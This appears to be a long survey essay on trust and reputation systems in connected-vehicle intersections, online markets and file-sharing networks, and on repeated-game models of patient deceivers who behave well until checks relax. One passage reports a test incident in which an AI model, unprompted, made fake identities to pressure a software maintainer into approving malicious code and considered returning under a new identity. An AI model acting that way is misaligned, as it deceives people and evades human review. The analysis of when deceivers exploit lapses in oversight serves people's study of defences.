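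In practice the delay is harmless. The steps last on the order of a millisecond, and at the top speed of 30 m/s a car covers 9 cm in three milliseconds. Even if F starts at the minimum gap, its reported position must gain 30.8 m on A before B's own gap to A becomes too small. With F at top speed and A at 15 m/s, that takes about two seconds. F could report a sudden jump instead, but that would fail the physics check and F would lose 50.

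A larger h could repair the proof. With h = 2, a car with no violations settles at 0.92, and the lightest violation takes it to 0.89 in one step, but this works only if γ is between about 0.87 and 0.91. Below that range, even a car with no violations never reaches 0.9, and above it, the lightest violation no longer takes such a car below 0.9 in one step.

A γ of 0.9 is also a very short memory if a step lasts a millisecond. A longer memory lets good cars store more credit, which makes the same penalties count for less (h is again close to 0):

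| γ | Most credit a car can hold | Penalty needed to cancel it at once | Steps until a car that breaks only the intersection rules falls below 0.9 | Steps until a car is trusted again after one physically impossible report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24 | 2.7 | 3 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 240 | 26.7 | 29 | 63 |
| 0.999 | 2,400 | 267 | 288 | Its score never falls below 0.9 |

With γ = 0.9, the coordinator would trust a car again 28 steps after the car reported an impossible movement, and those steps could last only a few hundredths of a second. With γ = 0.999, one such report wouldn't make the coordinator distrust the car. A designer therefore has to choose the memory and the penalties together. The problem is smaller for a fake car that real cars should be able to see, because it fails the first check at every step and its score stays near 0.

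If violations don't count for more than good behavior, a good record protects an attacker. Cheng and colleagues simulated lines of ten cars driving in formation and counted each observation as one unit of good or bad evidence. Cars that attacked on their first trip lost trust very quickly, but a car with a good record from earlier trips lost trust more slowly. Müller and colleagues avoid this by comparing each report with the largest group of reports that agree with one another, so several cars with low trust can overrule one with a high reputation.

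### What the simulations measured

In one simulation of the 2023 scheme, an attacker used a fake car to try to bring two real cars too close together. The attack worked both within a lane and at a merging point when the scheme ran without the longer lists, but the real cars kept their gaps when the lists were included.

In the other simulations, which dealt with traffic jams, the largest gain came from a method that used the cars' speeds and lanes and ignored their trust scores. The researchers put 2 to 8 abnormally slow cars into three of the eight lanes. Under first come, first served, other cars had to wait for the slow ones, and the average travel time was between 270 and about 300 seconds. When the coordinator instead gave each lane a priority based on its share of the slow traffic and moved cars in the worst lanes back in the queue, the average never exceeded 74 seconds.

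A separate test measured the effect of reordering by trust when 2% to 15% of the cars were fake. The real cars had shorter travel times and used less fuel. Their energy use also improved when few cars were fake, but that benefit disappeared as the share grew. The 2023 paper plots these results without giving the numbers in its text, and the gains can't be compared directly with the 74 seconds because the traffic was different. The evidence for using trust is therefore stronger for preventing crashes than for saving time.

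### Attackers that avoid collisions

The safety proof assumes that attackers don't collide with other cars and don't try to. This is trivially true of a car that doesn't exist. For real cars, a follow-up paper, *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2024), gives the reason that attackers want to avoid losses to themselves. That is reasonable for a self-interested driver who wants to get through the intersection sooner, but it is a poor assumption about a hostile driver, or about someone who has taken over another person's car remotely and wouldn't bear the damage.

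The assumption also excludes an honest car whose brakes have failed, since the 2023 paper defines an uncooperative car as one that is unusually slow. The scheme could do little in these cases anyway, because a low score makes the coordinator look further ahead for cars to avoid. That doesn't help a driver when the distrusted car is approaching from behind.

### Priority as a reward for trust

A high score doesn't get a car a smaller gap, but it can get it an earlier place in the queue. The coordinator watches for cars whose score is 0.1 or less and isn't rising. If their share of the traffic reaches a set level, the coordinator reorders the queue from the first such car onward, with the most trusted cars first. Cars can't overtake within a lane, so an honest car behind a distrusted one moves back with it. The coordinator reorders cars only where they all still have room to stop. Stopping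 from 30 m/s takes 76 m at full braking, so with the minimum gap the reordering zone has to end at least 80 m before the merging point.

The 2023 paper presents this ordering as an incentive for cars to earn trust quickly after they arrive. It gives honest drivers a reason to follow the rules, but it also gives cars a reason to fake trustworthiness and damage each other's scores. The first check requires the cars that report seeing a car to match the cars that should see it. Taken literally, this means a car fails the check if even one report is missing. Suppose three cars with scores of 0.95 should see an honest car, and one of them withholds its report. The penalty is 1,000 × 0.95³, or about 857, and with γ = 0.9 the honest car's score drops from nearly 1 to about 0.03. The gaps around it remain safe, but it may lose its place. The simulations tested fake cars and slow cars, but not real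 cars that withhold reports.

### A later version that also rewards trust with looser control

Ahmad and colleagues changed the scheme in 2024 so that trust can loosen control as well as tighten it. The new version applies the robot controller's α rule to a car's spare distance, which is the distance beyond the required gap. It sets α to a constant times the trust score of the car ahead. If the constant is 0.2 and the spare distance is 20 m, a follower may close in at up to 2 m/s on a car with a score of 0.5 and up to 4 m/s on one with a score of 1. Every car starts with a score of 0, so at first a follower may not use up any spare distance behind a newcomer.

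This is more cautious than the robot scheme. A car has to earn its first trust, and since the score can't exceed 1, α can't exceed the constant. The required gap also stays the same for everyone. A patient deceiver can make others approach faster, but only up to a limit the designer chose in advance.

In simulations with 30 cars, adding trust to the controller cut average travel time by 17% to 20% and fuel use by 4% to 6%. The controller without trust used a fixed α of 0.1. If the trust-based controller calculated α with the simple product in the paper's example, its constant must have been above 0.1, because a lower one could only have made the cars more cautious. Some of these reductions may therefore have come from a higher α for every car, as in the robot experiments.

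The 2024 version also protects against small falsehoods that a trust score is likely to miss, such as when an attacker shifts a car's reported position by an amount that looks like ordinary sensor error. The new controller widens the gap enough to cover the worst error within a known bound. For errors of up to 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed, every car keeps an extra 3.8 m, whatever the trust scores. In a simulation that combined fake cars with falsified data, cars collided under the 2023 scheme but not under the new one. Cars also recalculate their controls only when positions, speeds or trust scores have changed by a set amount, which reduces the number of messages an attacker could tamper with.

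A riskier addition deals with cars that the coordinator treats as fake. If a car's score stays below 0.9 and doesn't rise for a set period, the coordinator starts moving it toward the back of the queue. A real car directly behind it may then ignore the spacing rule and drive through the reported position, but only if its own sensors should be able to detect a car there and don't. In simulated attacks based on *Evaluations of Cyberattacks on Cooperative Control of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier study by the same group, the addition brought average travel time almost back to its level without an attack.

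Here a low score removes a safety margin, and safety depends on the follower's vision. The paper proves that a real car wrongly labelled as fake is safe, but the proof assumes that the follower will see it. When the researchers tested such mistakes with vision systems that were 85% to 95% accurate, between 95% and 99.96% of runs were free of collisions. (They report 100 runs per scenario, so the 99.96% can't come from a single scenario.) A car that stopped for a possibly fake obstacle would lose time but avoid the risk of these collisions.

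In *Trust-MARL* (2025), automated cars at a motorway entrance also learn to adjust how much they cooperate with other vehicles based on trust, which depends on how those vehicles have behaved.

### Attacks on vehicle trust scores

Many vehicle networks use trust scores to decide whether to believe a warning about a hazard ahead, and recent work studies attackers who plan around those scores. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) considers attackers who report potholes and light congestion truthfully, then lie about an accident or a sudden road closure. To counter this, IPEK makes rewards and penalties larger for serious events. With its published settings, the basic penalty rate for a lie about a critical event is about 12 times the rate for a lie about a trivial one, and about 22 times the reward rate for a truthful report of a trivial one.

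This helped in simulations with up to 25% attackers, where IPEK identified attackers better than the Beta rule under all eight attacks tested. It wrongly flagged between 0.9% and 15.5% of honest cars, compared with 7.8% to 49.7% for the Beta rule. If the attackers also lied about one another's conduct, every method failed once they made up about a third of the vehicles. Beyond that point, the colluding cars can supply the consensus that the system uses to judge the other cars.

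A more careful attacker monitors its own trust score. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, simulated a system that expels cars whose trust score stays below 0.35, and attackers that lie about serious events only while their score is at least 0.45. When 25% of cars were attackers, the system's F1 score for detecting them fell from 0.951 to 0.560. (F1 reaches 1 only if the system catches every attacker and no honest car.) But the error rate in drivers' decisions about hazards was between 3.2% and 3.6%, no higher than under the same attacks without this precaution, because the attackers had to be honest most of the time to keep their trust scores up.

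This is good evidence that a threshold can restrain a deceiver even when it fails to expose one. The evidence applies to harm that accumulates over many small lies, not to a single lie damaging enough to be worth the lost score. The study also proves a limit on how far one report can influence a decision, but with the simulations' settings the limit is too loose to rule out that a single attacker with a score of 0.45 could reverse a narrow decision.

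Attackers can also make an honest car look dishonest. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies cars that pool their sensor data to see around obstacles. The usual defence is to distrust a car whose observations conflict with those of the others. The researchers designed physical objects that a laser scanner detects from most directions but misses from one. An attacker places such an object where the targeted car will miss it and the others will detect it. The targeted car honestly reports an empty space and is therefore distrusted, even though no car has to send false data for the attack to work.

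In the attack's most successful case, the defence distrusted the targeted car in 87.76% of scenarios, compared with 12.93% when there was no attack. Defences that reacted strongly to a single disagreement were generally the easiest to exploit. Less sensitive defences resisted the attack but were less able to detect a real lie about one object. The intersection's first check, with its penalty of 1,000, is a sensitive one.

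Wrongly distrusting a car does more harm when cars pool their sensor data than in the 2023 intersection scheme, where it adds constraints and perhaps a delay. Excluding an honest car from the pool removes information that the others may need. Leaving out the targeted car altogether lowered detection accuracy by 4.8 to 10.6 percentage points, even with no adversarial object present.

Liu and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100% by having each car mark the areas where its own view is doubtful, so that the defence ignores disagreements there. *Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC* (2026) also has a car assess its own perception, using a trust score that measures whether the car's picture of the scene agrees with its sensors and the traffic rules. When the score falls below a threshold, the car switches from fuel-saving driving to a safe fallback manoeuvre.

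## Online markets and file sharing: how reputations are built and faked

A buyer on a large online market has usually never dealt with the seller and may never do so again. The buyer often pays first and learns days later whether the goods are coming. Buyers therefore rely on the seller's reputation, and they protect themselves mostly by choosing whom to pay in advance and how much. Reputations are easier to fake here than at an intersection, because a roadside computer can check whether a car's report is physically possible, while nobody can easily check a stranger's opinion of a microphone.

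### Adding up ratings

The simplest way to pool reports is to add them up. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes how eBay did this at the time. Buyers and sellers rated each other after a sale, +1 for good or −1 for bad, and a trader's reputation was the sum of the ratings from the last six months.

A reputation score that subtracts negative ratings from positive ones rewards volume as well as honesty. *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2009) describes a seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month. If every buyer leaves a rating, this seller gains 960 points a month and has 5,760 after six months, while an honest seller with 100 sales a month has 600. Using the percentage of positive ratings would remove the advantage of size,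 but the dishonest seller's 98% would still look like a good record.

### EigenTrust: counting the opinions of reputable peers for more

Kamvar and colleagues wanted a reputation system for file-sharing networks, in which computers (peers) send files directly to one another. Anyone could join under any name, and some peers answered requests with fake files. No company collected ratings. A peer that relied only on its own experience would have information about very few others, and asking every other peer before each download would clog the network.

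EigenTrust gives each peer a single score that the whole network shares. Each peer rates every other peer by the number of good downloads it got from that peer minus the number of bad ones, counting negative results as zero. It then divides each rating by the total of its ratings, so that they add up to 1 and it can't give an accomplice an arbitrarily high rating. A peer's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the score of the peer that gave it. Because the scores depend on one another, the network repeats the calculation until they settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulation with 1,000 peers.

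In a network of four peers, P and H are honest, while X and Y send out fake files. P has had nine good downloads from H and one from X, so it gives H a trust score of 0.9 and X a score of 0.1. H has downloaded only from P and gives it a score of 1. X and Y give each other a score of 1.

A peer's score is the share of time that an imaginary walker spends there. The walker moves from peer to peer, choosing each next stop according to the current peer's opinions. From P, it goes to X one time in ten. From X it can only go to Y, and from Y only back to X, so it eventually gets stuck between them and the two cheats end up with all the trust.

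To prevent this, the designers name a few *pre-trusted peers* that they know to be honest. At each step the walker has a fixed chance of jumping back to one of them. If P is the only pre-trusted peer and the chance is 20%, the scores satisfy these equations:

- P = 0.2 + 0.8 × H
- H = 0.8 × 0.9 × P
- X = 0.8 × (0.1 × P + Y)
- Y = 0.8 × X

The solution is in the second row of this table. The other rows change one condition at a time.

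| Condition | P | H | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trusted peer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% chance of returning to P | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 50% chance of returning to P | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 20% chance, but X and Y give no opinions | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Praising each other still raises the pair's share from 4% to 19%, but it can only multiply trust that came from outside the pair. If P had never received a good file from X, the pair would score 0 however highly they rated each other. Opening a hundred more accounts wouldn't raise their combined score either, because the walker would enter and leave their group as often as before.

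A higher chance of returning to the pre-trusted peers lowers the cheats' scores, but it also makes all scores depend more on those peers and less on other peers' experiences. If a pre-trusted peer is dishonest, returning to it helps the attackers. Kamvar and colleagues therefore suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers.

Peers then use the scores to decide where to download. If they always picked the peer with the highest score, that peer would serve almost every request it could answer. Kamvar and colleagues instead made the chance of choosing a peer proportional to its score, and reserved a 10% chance for peers with a score of 0 so that newcomers could start a record.

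In simulations, using EigenTrust scores to decide which peers to download from worked very well against simple attackers. When 40% of peers were malicious and praised each other, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Much of that 10% came from honest peers, which sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. The simulations assumed that the network calculated the scores correctly. In practice, several peers calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a coordinated group that controlled over 40% of the network could falsify scores.

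### False praise and false complaints

Ratings are only useful if they describe real dealings honestly. In *ballot stuffing*, accomplices praise a seller for sales that never took place, and in *bad mouthing* they complain about a rival. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) describes both and reviews the defences. One defence discards ratings that differ sharply from the rest. It works fairly well while false ratings are in the minority, but once they are the majority it can discard the honest ones. Colluding cars defeated the vehicle networks' trust scores in a similar way.

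Another defence is to hide traders' identities from each other. A group that wants to damage a particular rival then has trouble identifying that rival. The method does less against false praise, because a seller can still signal to accomplices, for example by setting prices that end in particular decimal digits.

A market can also demand proof that a sale took place, but colluders can produce real transactions among themselves. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) reports that researchers saw this in Maze, a working file-sharing network. Colluders who deal almost only with each other leave a visible pattern, but finding such groups is computationally hard, so designers have to rely on approximate methods. A market can also make fake sales more expensive by charging a commission on every sale.

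Some systems ignore complaints. Nobody can then damage a rival with false reports, but honest customers can't warn each other about a cheat. Reacting slowly to complaints has a milder version of the same trade-off, as it did for the cars that pool their sensor data.

Another weakness of EigenTrust is that it assumes a peer that sends good files also gives honest opinions. Kamvar and colleagues simulated "spies" that sent only good files and used the trust they earned to recommend accomplices that sent only fakes. The spies had to send about 400 good files to cause about 5,000 fake downloads, while attackers that mixed good and fake files themselves had to send more than 1,000 good ones. The spies' own records stayed clean, but a network that scored peers separately as witnesses, as Wang, Hang and Singh do, could catch them.

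### Many accounts and new accounts

Douceur gave the Sybil attack its name in a 2002 paper. The attack works because reputation systems rate accounts, not the people or programs behind them. In EigenTrust, extra accounts don't increase the total trust of a closed group, but they can take over the 10% of downloads set aside for unknown peers. If five honest newcomers share that pool with 100 fake ones, and all are equally likely to be chosen, the honest newcomers together supply about 0.5% of the network's downloads and have almost no chance to earn a reputation.

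In *whitewashing*, a trader drops an account with a bad record and returns under a new name. This helps the trader whenever a new account scores higher than one with a bad record. Under the Beta rule, for example, a seller with one good sale and three bad ones scores 0.33, while a new account scores 0.5. EigenTrust removes this incentive by giving both a score of 0, but an honest newcomer then has the same score as a known cheat.

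### Good conduct as cover

A reputation is an average over time, customers and deals of different sizes, and an attacker can exploit each of these averages. The simplest method is to alternate good and bad conduct. In another EigenTrust simulation, 20 of the 73 peers were malicious and sent a mix of real and fake files. They did the most harm when they sent real files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. That was nearly three times the share when a larger group sent only fakes. Attackers can also take turns, with one team rebuilding its reputation through good behavior while another cheats.

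Rare harm is even harder to detect. Kamvar and colleagues describe a peer that sends a virus once in every 100 requests, and they acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't address this case. In their simulations, an honest peer sends about five bad files in every 100, so its good files outnumber its bad ones by about 90. For the virus sender the difference is 98, so it looks more trustworthy than the honest peer.

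A seller can also treat most customers well and cheat a chosen few. The victims' complaints barely lower the seller's average rating, so the next victim sees a good record. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer should combine the shared score with its own experience, which protects only those who have already been cheated.

The *large-deal attack* exploits systems that count every sale equally. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 25% of the price on honest sales, sells 49 cables for $10 each and then sells a camera for $2,000:

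| | Honest seller | Cheat who never ships the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on 49 cables | $122.50 | $122.50 |
| Profit on the camera | $500 | $2,000 |
| Total | $622.50 | $2,122.50 |
| Share of ratings that are good | 100% | 98% |
| Share of customers' money honestly earned | 100% | 20% |

The cheat earns more than three times as much and still has a 98% rating.

Sellers can also exploit the delay before ratings appear. A buyer may wait two weeks before realising that a parcel isn't coming. In that time, a seller who takes 20 orders a day at $10 each and ships nothing can collect $2,800 while keeping a spotless record. If the seller then leaves the market for good, the complaints no longer matter to them. Game theorists use repeated games to study when this kind of final betrayal is profitable.

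### Cheating sellers against published trust models

Researchers had often tested trust models against sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested five models against sellers that plan their cheating. Their simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random half the time, and 250 that followed a cheating strategy. All sellers charged the same price for the same product. Buyers learned after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them. They always reported this truthfully, which made the test easier for the models.

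In a model by Tran and Cohen, buyers learn only from their own purchases. The Beta rule pools everyone's reports, while TRAVOS starts from the buyer's own record of dealings with the seller. Yu and Singh's model distinguishes distrust from lack of knowledge. In Kerr and Cohen's model, Basic Trunits, the market operator gives sellers units of trust, and a seller has to lock up enough of them to cover the value of each sale. Sellers earn more units by selling honestly and lose the locked ones if they cheat.

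The table gives the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's. Above 100, cheating paid better than honesty.

| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta rule | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Behave for 45 days, cheat for 15, open a new account | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Deliver small orders, cheat on large ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
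| Always cheat, then open a new account | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Sell honestly through many accounts | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Several cheating strategies at once | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

Four of the five models made random cheating unprofitable, but all five lost to several of the planned strategies. A cheater could run every strategy at once from different accounts, so it didn't need to know which model the market used, and the strategies that failed cost it nothing. Kerr and Cohen excluded honest selling through many accounts from the combined test because its success would have hidden the effect of everything else.

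Sellers that cheated from the first day did better in most of the markets than those that first behaved well for 45 days. The immediate cheats could advertise every product, including those they had no way of supplying, which crowded out the honest offers. If a cheat lists a product through nine accounts and one honest seller lists it too, a buyer with no other information has a 90% chance of losing the money and only a 10% chance of finding a seller worth going back to.

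TRAVOS did worse than the Beta rule against sellers who cheat on large deals because it limits how much it relies on witnesses and favors the buyer's own record, both of which delay the warning when a seller starts cheating. These precautions would help if witnesses lied, but Kerr and Cohen's witnesses never did.

The largest percentages exaggerate what cheats gain, because they compare the cheats with honest sellers who had lost most of their business. The market was also harsh, since a third of the sellers were planned cheats and accounts were free. Kerr and Cohen didn't run the market without any trust model, so their results don't show that buyers would do better to ignore reputation. But they chose the cheats' settings arbitrarily, and a seller that adjusted them could probably earn more.

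### The confidence trick and a defence against it

A patient deceiver can stay after one betrayal and cheat again. Salehi-Abari and White study a trader that cooperates a fixed number of times, cheats once and then repeats the cycle. In their example, a bakery orders 50 kg of flour a day from a mill and doubles its order after ten good deliveries. The mill then sends bad flour at full price, and the bakery goes back to 50 kg. After ten more good deliveries, the bakery doubles its order again, and the mill sends bad flour again.

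They tried the pattern on three trust models, including an early one by Yu and Singh. In that model the score runs from −1 to 1 and starts at 0. With the settings in the experiment, each good deal closes 5% of the gap between the score and 1. The penalty for a betrayal is nominally ten times the reward for a good deal, but when the score is above 0.5, a betrayal only doubles the gap. Fourteen good deals shrink the gap to 49% of its size, so a trader that cheats once after every 14 still gains trust overall. If it cheats after every 20 instead, its score just after each of the first four betrayals is 0.28, 0.49, 0.63 and 0.74.

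The other two models, Regret and FIRE, did no better. Regret's score settled at 0.66 for a trader that cheated after every five good deals and at 0.95 for one that cheated after every 40. FIRE gives recent deals more weight, so its score fell further each time a trader cheated, but it never fell below 0.74 for the trader that cheated after every 40 good deals.

Their defence is to make each betrayal count for more than the last and let trust return more slowly afterwards. A second bakery that follows this policy cuts its order to 40 kg after the first bad delivery and waits for 20 good deliveries before increasing it. It cuts the order further after each new trick and cancels the contract after five rounds. When a trader cheats after 20 good deals, the modified formula lowers its reward rate from 5% to 2.5% and raises its penalty setting from 0.5 to 0.62. Good conduct can restore the reward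 rate but not the penalty setting. In the simulations, every version of the trick ended with a low score, although traders lasted longer if they cheated less often.

This defence could also make customers distrust honest suppliers, an effect the experiments didn't measure. The formula treats accidents and tricks alike, and the most careful trickster in the test cheated once in 41 deals. An honest supplier with a 2.4% failure rate would have much the same record, and the honest peers in the EigenTrust simulations failed twice as often. The defence therefore suits dealings where honest failures are very rare, or where the victim can tell an accident from a trick.

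Salehi-Abari and White (2010) later proved that a cheat can exploit four kinds of trust model forever by repeating a cycle of good deals and betrayal of the right length. No fixed cycle works forever against a model they call AER, because regaining the same level of trust takes more good deals each time. The proof doesn't cover a cheat that waits longer after each betrayal, but that cheat would at least have to behave well for longer and longer periods.

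### What the defences cost

Free accounts make most of these attacks easier, so the obvious remedy is to charge for them. In the delayed-ratings example, the cheat collects $2,800 every two weeks, while an honest seller with the same orders earns $700. If the cheat can get 20 orders a day from a brand-new account, opening one has to cost more than $2,100 to make cheating less profitable than honest selling. An honest newcomer would need 42 days of profit to earn that back, and many would never join.

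Members of a market can also discourage cheating by distrusting newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study communities in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. A cheat who changes names is then treated as a newcomer again. They prove that in a large population whose members meet at random, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one. So where people can easily take new identities, clever design can't remove the harm of treating strangers worse than they deserve. The later car scheme treated newcomers similarly by starting every car with a score of 0.

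Weighting ratings by value only partly solves the large-deal attack. The camera seller's score would fall to about 20% after the fraud, but it would still be perfect when the buyer decides to pay. To protect that first buyer, the market has to limit the size of a deal based on the seller's record. Basic Trunits does this, and under it large-deal cheats earned only 35% as much as honest sellers. The limit also restricts an honest cable seller who wants to sell cameras. If past sales had to add up to the price of the next deal, that seller would need 200 cable sales first.

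Two accomplices could get around such a rule by pretending to trade one $2,000 camera. With a 10% commission, the fake sale costs them $200 and earns as much standing as those 200 cables. In Basic Trunits, a seller with steady business also earns more units than it needs and can cheat with the surplus at no loss. A *bond*, money that a seller forfeits if it deceives a buyer, doesn't build up like this, and language-model sellers can post one too.

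Discounting past behavior faster exposes a trader that has recently turned bad. Hoffman and colleagues warn that it also gives false complaints more force, since a few recent lies can outweigh years of good service. Old fraud counts for less too, which helps confidence tricksters. CORE, a system for wireless networks in which devices pass on each other's messages, instead gives older observations more weight so that a device isn't punished for a brief fault. A device with a long good record can then misbehave for a while before its score falls much.

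Identity checks address whitewashing and Sybil attacks. In a scheme described by Such, a trusted provider issues each agent one permanent identity per system, and others consider only reputations attached to those identities. The scheme needs a provider that everyone accepts, and an attacker who compromises that provider can undermine the whole system. Other researchers look at friendships instead, because a person can open many accounts more easily than they can persuade many strangers to vouch for them. According to Such, this approach is poorly suited to software agents, whose owners may not know one another.

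### Evidence from real markets and from an AI agent

Hoffman and colleagues cite research on online trading in which reputation systems helped buyers avoid fraud and let reputable sellers charge higher prices. Those higher prices give honest sellers a reason to stay honest, but they also make faking a reputation more profitable.

A buyer learns little from a near-perfect score when almost everyone has one. According to Such, about 99% of eBay ratings were positive on average, possibly because traders could see who had rated them and might retaliate. The microphone seller with 20 faulty items a month would be only one percentage point below that average.

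Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that they received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the market. Some may have treated buyers worse because they no longer needed a good reputation. But sellers whose businesses were failing would also disappoint customers before giving up, and we can't tell from ratings alone which explanation is right.

Until recently, a person had to plan and run these schemes, even if software did some of the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off some safeguards, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. When the code was challenged, the model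 considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

A single case under test conditions is weak evidence of how often agents would do this elsewhere. But it does weaken any defence that relies on fake accounts taking up a person's time, such as Kamvar and colleagues' proposal to make each new peer solve a puzzle that computers couldn't. A human review of the code stopped the attack, and this was a minimum requirement that the fake accounts' support didn't lower. AISI notes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

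## Repeated games: how much trust can be risked on a patient deceiver

Many cheats in online markets behaved well until somebody trusted them, then took what they could. Game theorists study this strategy with *repeated games*, models in which the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. These models leave out most of what happens in a real market, but they let us calculate how much an agent can learn from another's good record and how much it can risk on that record.

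### When a good record carries no information

Suppose 95% of counterparts are honest and 5% are patient deceivers, and both kinds always do good work while the delegator checks it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a counterpart is a deceiver after n good rounds:

(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05

Each 1 is the chance that an agent of that kind gets through n rounds without a failure. Because these chances are equal, the number of clean rounds doesn't change the chance that the counterpart is a deceiver. After 49 clean rounds, the Beta rule gives the counterpart a score of 98%, but that chance is still 5%, the share of deceivers in the population.

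The result changes if the two kinds behave differently under inspection:

| Behaviour while the delegator checks | Chance of a deceiver after 49 clean rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither kind ever fails | 5% |
| Honest agents fail in 2% of rounds, deceivers never | 12.4% |
| Honest agents never fail, deceivers cheat in 10% of rounds | 0.03% |

In the second row, a spotless record makes it more likely that the agent is a deceiver, because deceivers take more care than honest agents. A delegator shouldn't give this too much weight, since some honest agents are better at their work than others. In the third row, the record is excellent evidence of honesty, but only because these deceivers are impatient. The delegator has to know how a deceiver would have behaved in those 49 rounds, and can't learn that from the record.

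### What the odds allow

Skipping checks can still be a good decision when the other agent's record is worthless as evidence, if deceivers are rare enough. Suppose skipping a check saves $2 and a betrayal costs $100. Suppose also that a deceiver strikes on the first unchecked deal, which is the worst case, and that the dealings then end.

Over ten deals, relaxing with an honest counterpart saves the delegator $20. There is a 95% chance that the counterpart is honest, so the expected gain is $19. A betrayal costs $100 and has a 5% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $5 and relaxing is worthwhile. Over two deals, the expected gain is only $3.80, which is less than the expected loss. If a betrayal costs $1,000, the expected loss is $50, and relaxing isn't worthwhile even over ten deals.

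In general, with a share q of deceivers, a saving s per deal, n deals to come and a loss L, relaxing pays when

(1 − q) × s × n > q × L

The n here counts future deals. Past deals matter only if they have changed q, and with patient deceivers they haven't. This is a problem for trust-adaptive caution, which usually relaxes late in a relationship. In a series of ten deals, a delegator that checks the first eight spends $16 on checks that reveal nothing about the counterpart's motives. It then relaxes with two deals left, when relaxing has an expected cost of $1.20. Skipping the checks from the start or checking all ten deals would have been better.

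Turned around, the formula gives a limit on exposure, meaning the most that a counterpart should be able to take:

| Deals to come | Largest acceptable loss with 5% deceivers | With 1% deceivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 | $198 |
| 2 | $76 | $396 |
| 10 | $380 | $1,980 |
| 50 | $1,900 | $9,900 |

A delegator with two deals left could therefore skip the checks if a spending cap kept the possible loss below $76. The cap has to limit the total a deceiver can take before anyone notices. If a deceiver can steal $100 four times before being discovered, the expected loss over ten deals is $20, which is more than the $19 gain.

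The policy can also change the share of deceivers. When delegators stop checking, deception becomes more profitable and more deceivers may turn up. In the ten-deal example, relaxing checks no longer benefits the delegator once deceivers make up more than one in six counterparts. A delegator that sets its policy by last year's share may underestimate the current share, because the policy itself may have raised it.

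### When an enemy spends its credibility

Cheating on the first unchecked deal is the worst case for the delegator, but it may not be the deceiver's best plan. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that is unsure of another agent's motives and can judge its reliability only from its behaviour. The other agent earns credibility by regularly supplying correct, useful information or doing helpful work. An enemy also has a reason to do this, because credibility brings bigger opportunities later. The theory also describes when an enemy benefits from exploiting the credibility it has built.

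A patient deceiver weighs what it could take today against a larger prize that may never come. Suppose a betrayal today would earn it $100, and each deal has a 10% chance of being the last. If a chance to take $150 is three deals away, waiting is worth 150 × 0.9³, or about $109, so the deceiver behaves well today. If the chance is four deals away, waiting is worth only about $98, so it betrays now. These figures leave out what it earns from honest work in the meantime, which would be another reason to wait. The danger is therefore greatest when a deal is unusually large compared with those likely to follow, or when the relationship seems about to end.

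A delegator could make the same calculation and check exactly those deals. The deceiver would then do better to strike at a less obvious moment, so each side loses by being fully predictable. When both are less predictable, the record becomes informative again. If half of all deceivers would strike at a certain tempting deal, and the counterpart acts honestly in it, the chance that it is a deceiver falls from 5% to 2.6%. After three such deals, the chance is below 0.7%.

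The delegator has to risk a loss to get this evidence, because the counterpart must have a real temptation to cheat. A deal that the delegator visibly checks doesn't tempt the counterpart. And passing up $100 shows little about what the counterpart would do for $10,000, since an enemy waiting for the larger prize would also pass up the $100.

Sobel offers the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. An enemy has to provide real services to become credible, and these can offset the eventual loss. If each unchecked deal saves the delegator $2, an enemy that waits for fifty deals before taking $100 has already saved the delegator that amount.

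### Raising the stakes slowly

Partners can also choose how tempting to make betrayal. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies a long-term partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. They start with low stakes and raise them over time. Watson shows that only one such gradual arrangement meets a strong condition on whether the partners would agree to replace their plan along the way.

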